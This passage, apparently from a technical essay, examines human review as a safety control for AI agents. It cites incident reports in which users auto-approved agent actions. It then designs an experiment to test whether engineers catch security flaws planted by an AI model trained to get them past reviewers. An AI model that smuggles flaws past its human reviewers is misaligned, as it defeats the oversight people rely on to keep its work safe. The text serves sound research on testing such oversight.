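The total in the last row includes 15 actions that the participants' own rules allowed without asking. Writing rules reduced the number of requests, but people approved more of the harmful ones they saw. The person's error rate therefore depends on the permission system, so a value of c measured with one system should not be used in a proof about another.

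Outside experiments, people can stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. The user's review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval. These figures don't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because the sample includes only incidents. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. A model of someone supervising agents therefore needs a state in which the person approves every request without reading it.

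### A claim that an experiment could refute

"Human review keeps this coding agent safe" is too vague to test. A hypothetical company could claim this instead:

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Professional software engineers from a named pool of contractors |
| Task | Accept or reject changes of up to 200 lines that a named AI model has made to a payment program |
| Time | Up to 30 minutes per change and ten changes in a day |
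| Error rates | At most 10% false acceptance of changes with a security flaw and at most 20% false rejection of sound ones |
| Adversary | The same model, after training to get flaws past other engineers from the pool |
| Refuted if | Engineers accept at least 22 of 150 flawed changes or reject at least 39 of 150 sound ones |

To test it, the company picks 150 engineers at random. Each sees ten changes, with one flawed change in a random position, and doesn't know how many are flawed. Every engineer gets a different flawed change, so that one very subtle flaw can't decide the result. Of the sound changes, the experimenters count only one per engineer, chosen in advance, which keeps those 150 results independent. A working attack proves that a flaw is real, but confirming that a change is sound is harder and takes specialists with plenty of time.

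If the true false-acceptance rate were 10 per cent, 22 or more acceptances would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. Eight or fewer would support the claim with 95 per cent confidence, and 9 to 21 would leave it undecided. Even if the true rate were 5 per cent, the company would have only about a two-thirds chance of getting eight or fewer. The corresponding limit for sound changes is 21 rejections.

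The test takes up to 750 hours of engineers' time, and the company would have to repeat it after retraining the model. A pass would show only that this adversary failed, since a stronger one might find flaws that the engineers miss. A failed test would be easier to interpret. The most careful group in the permission study approved 40 per cent of the harmful actions, and if the engineers did no better, about 60 of them would accept the flawed change.
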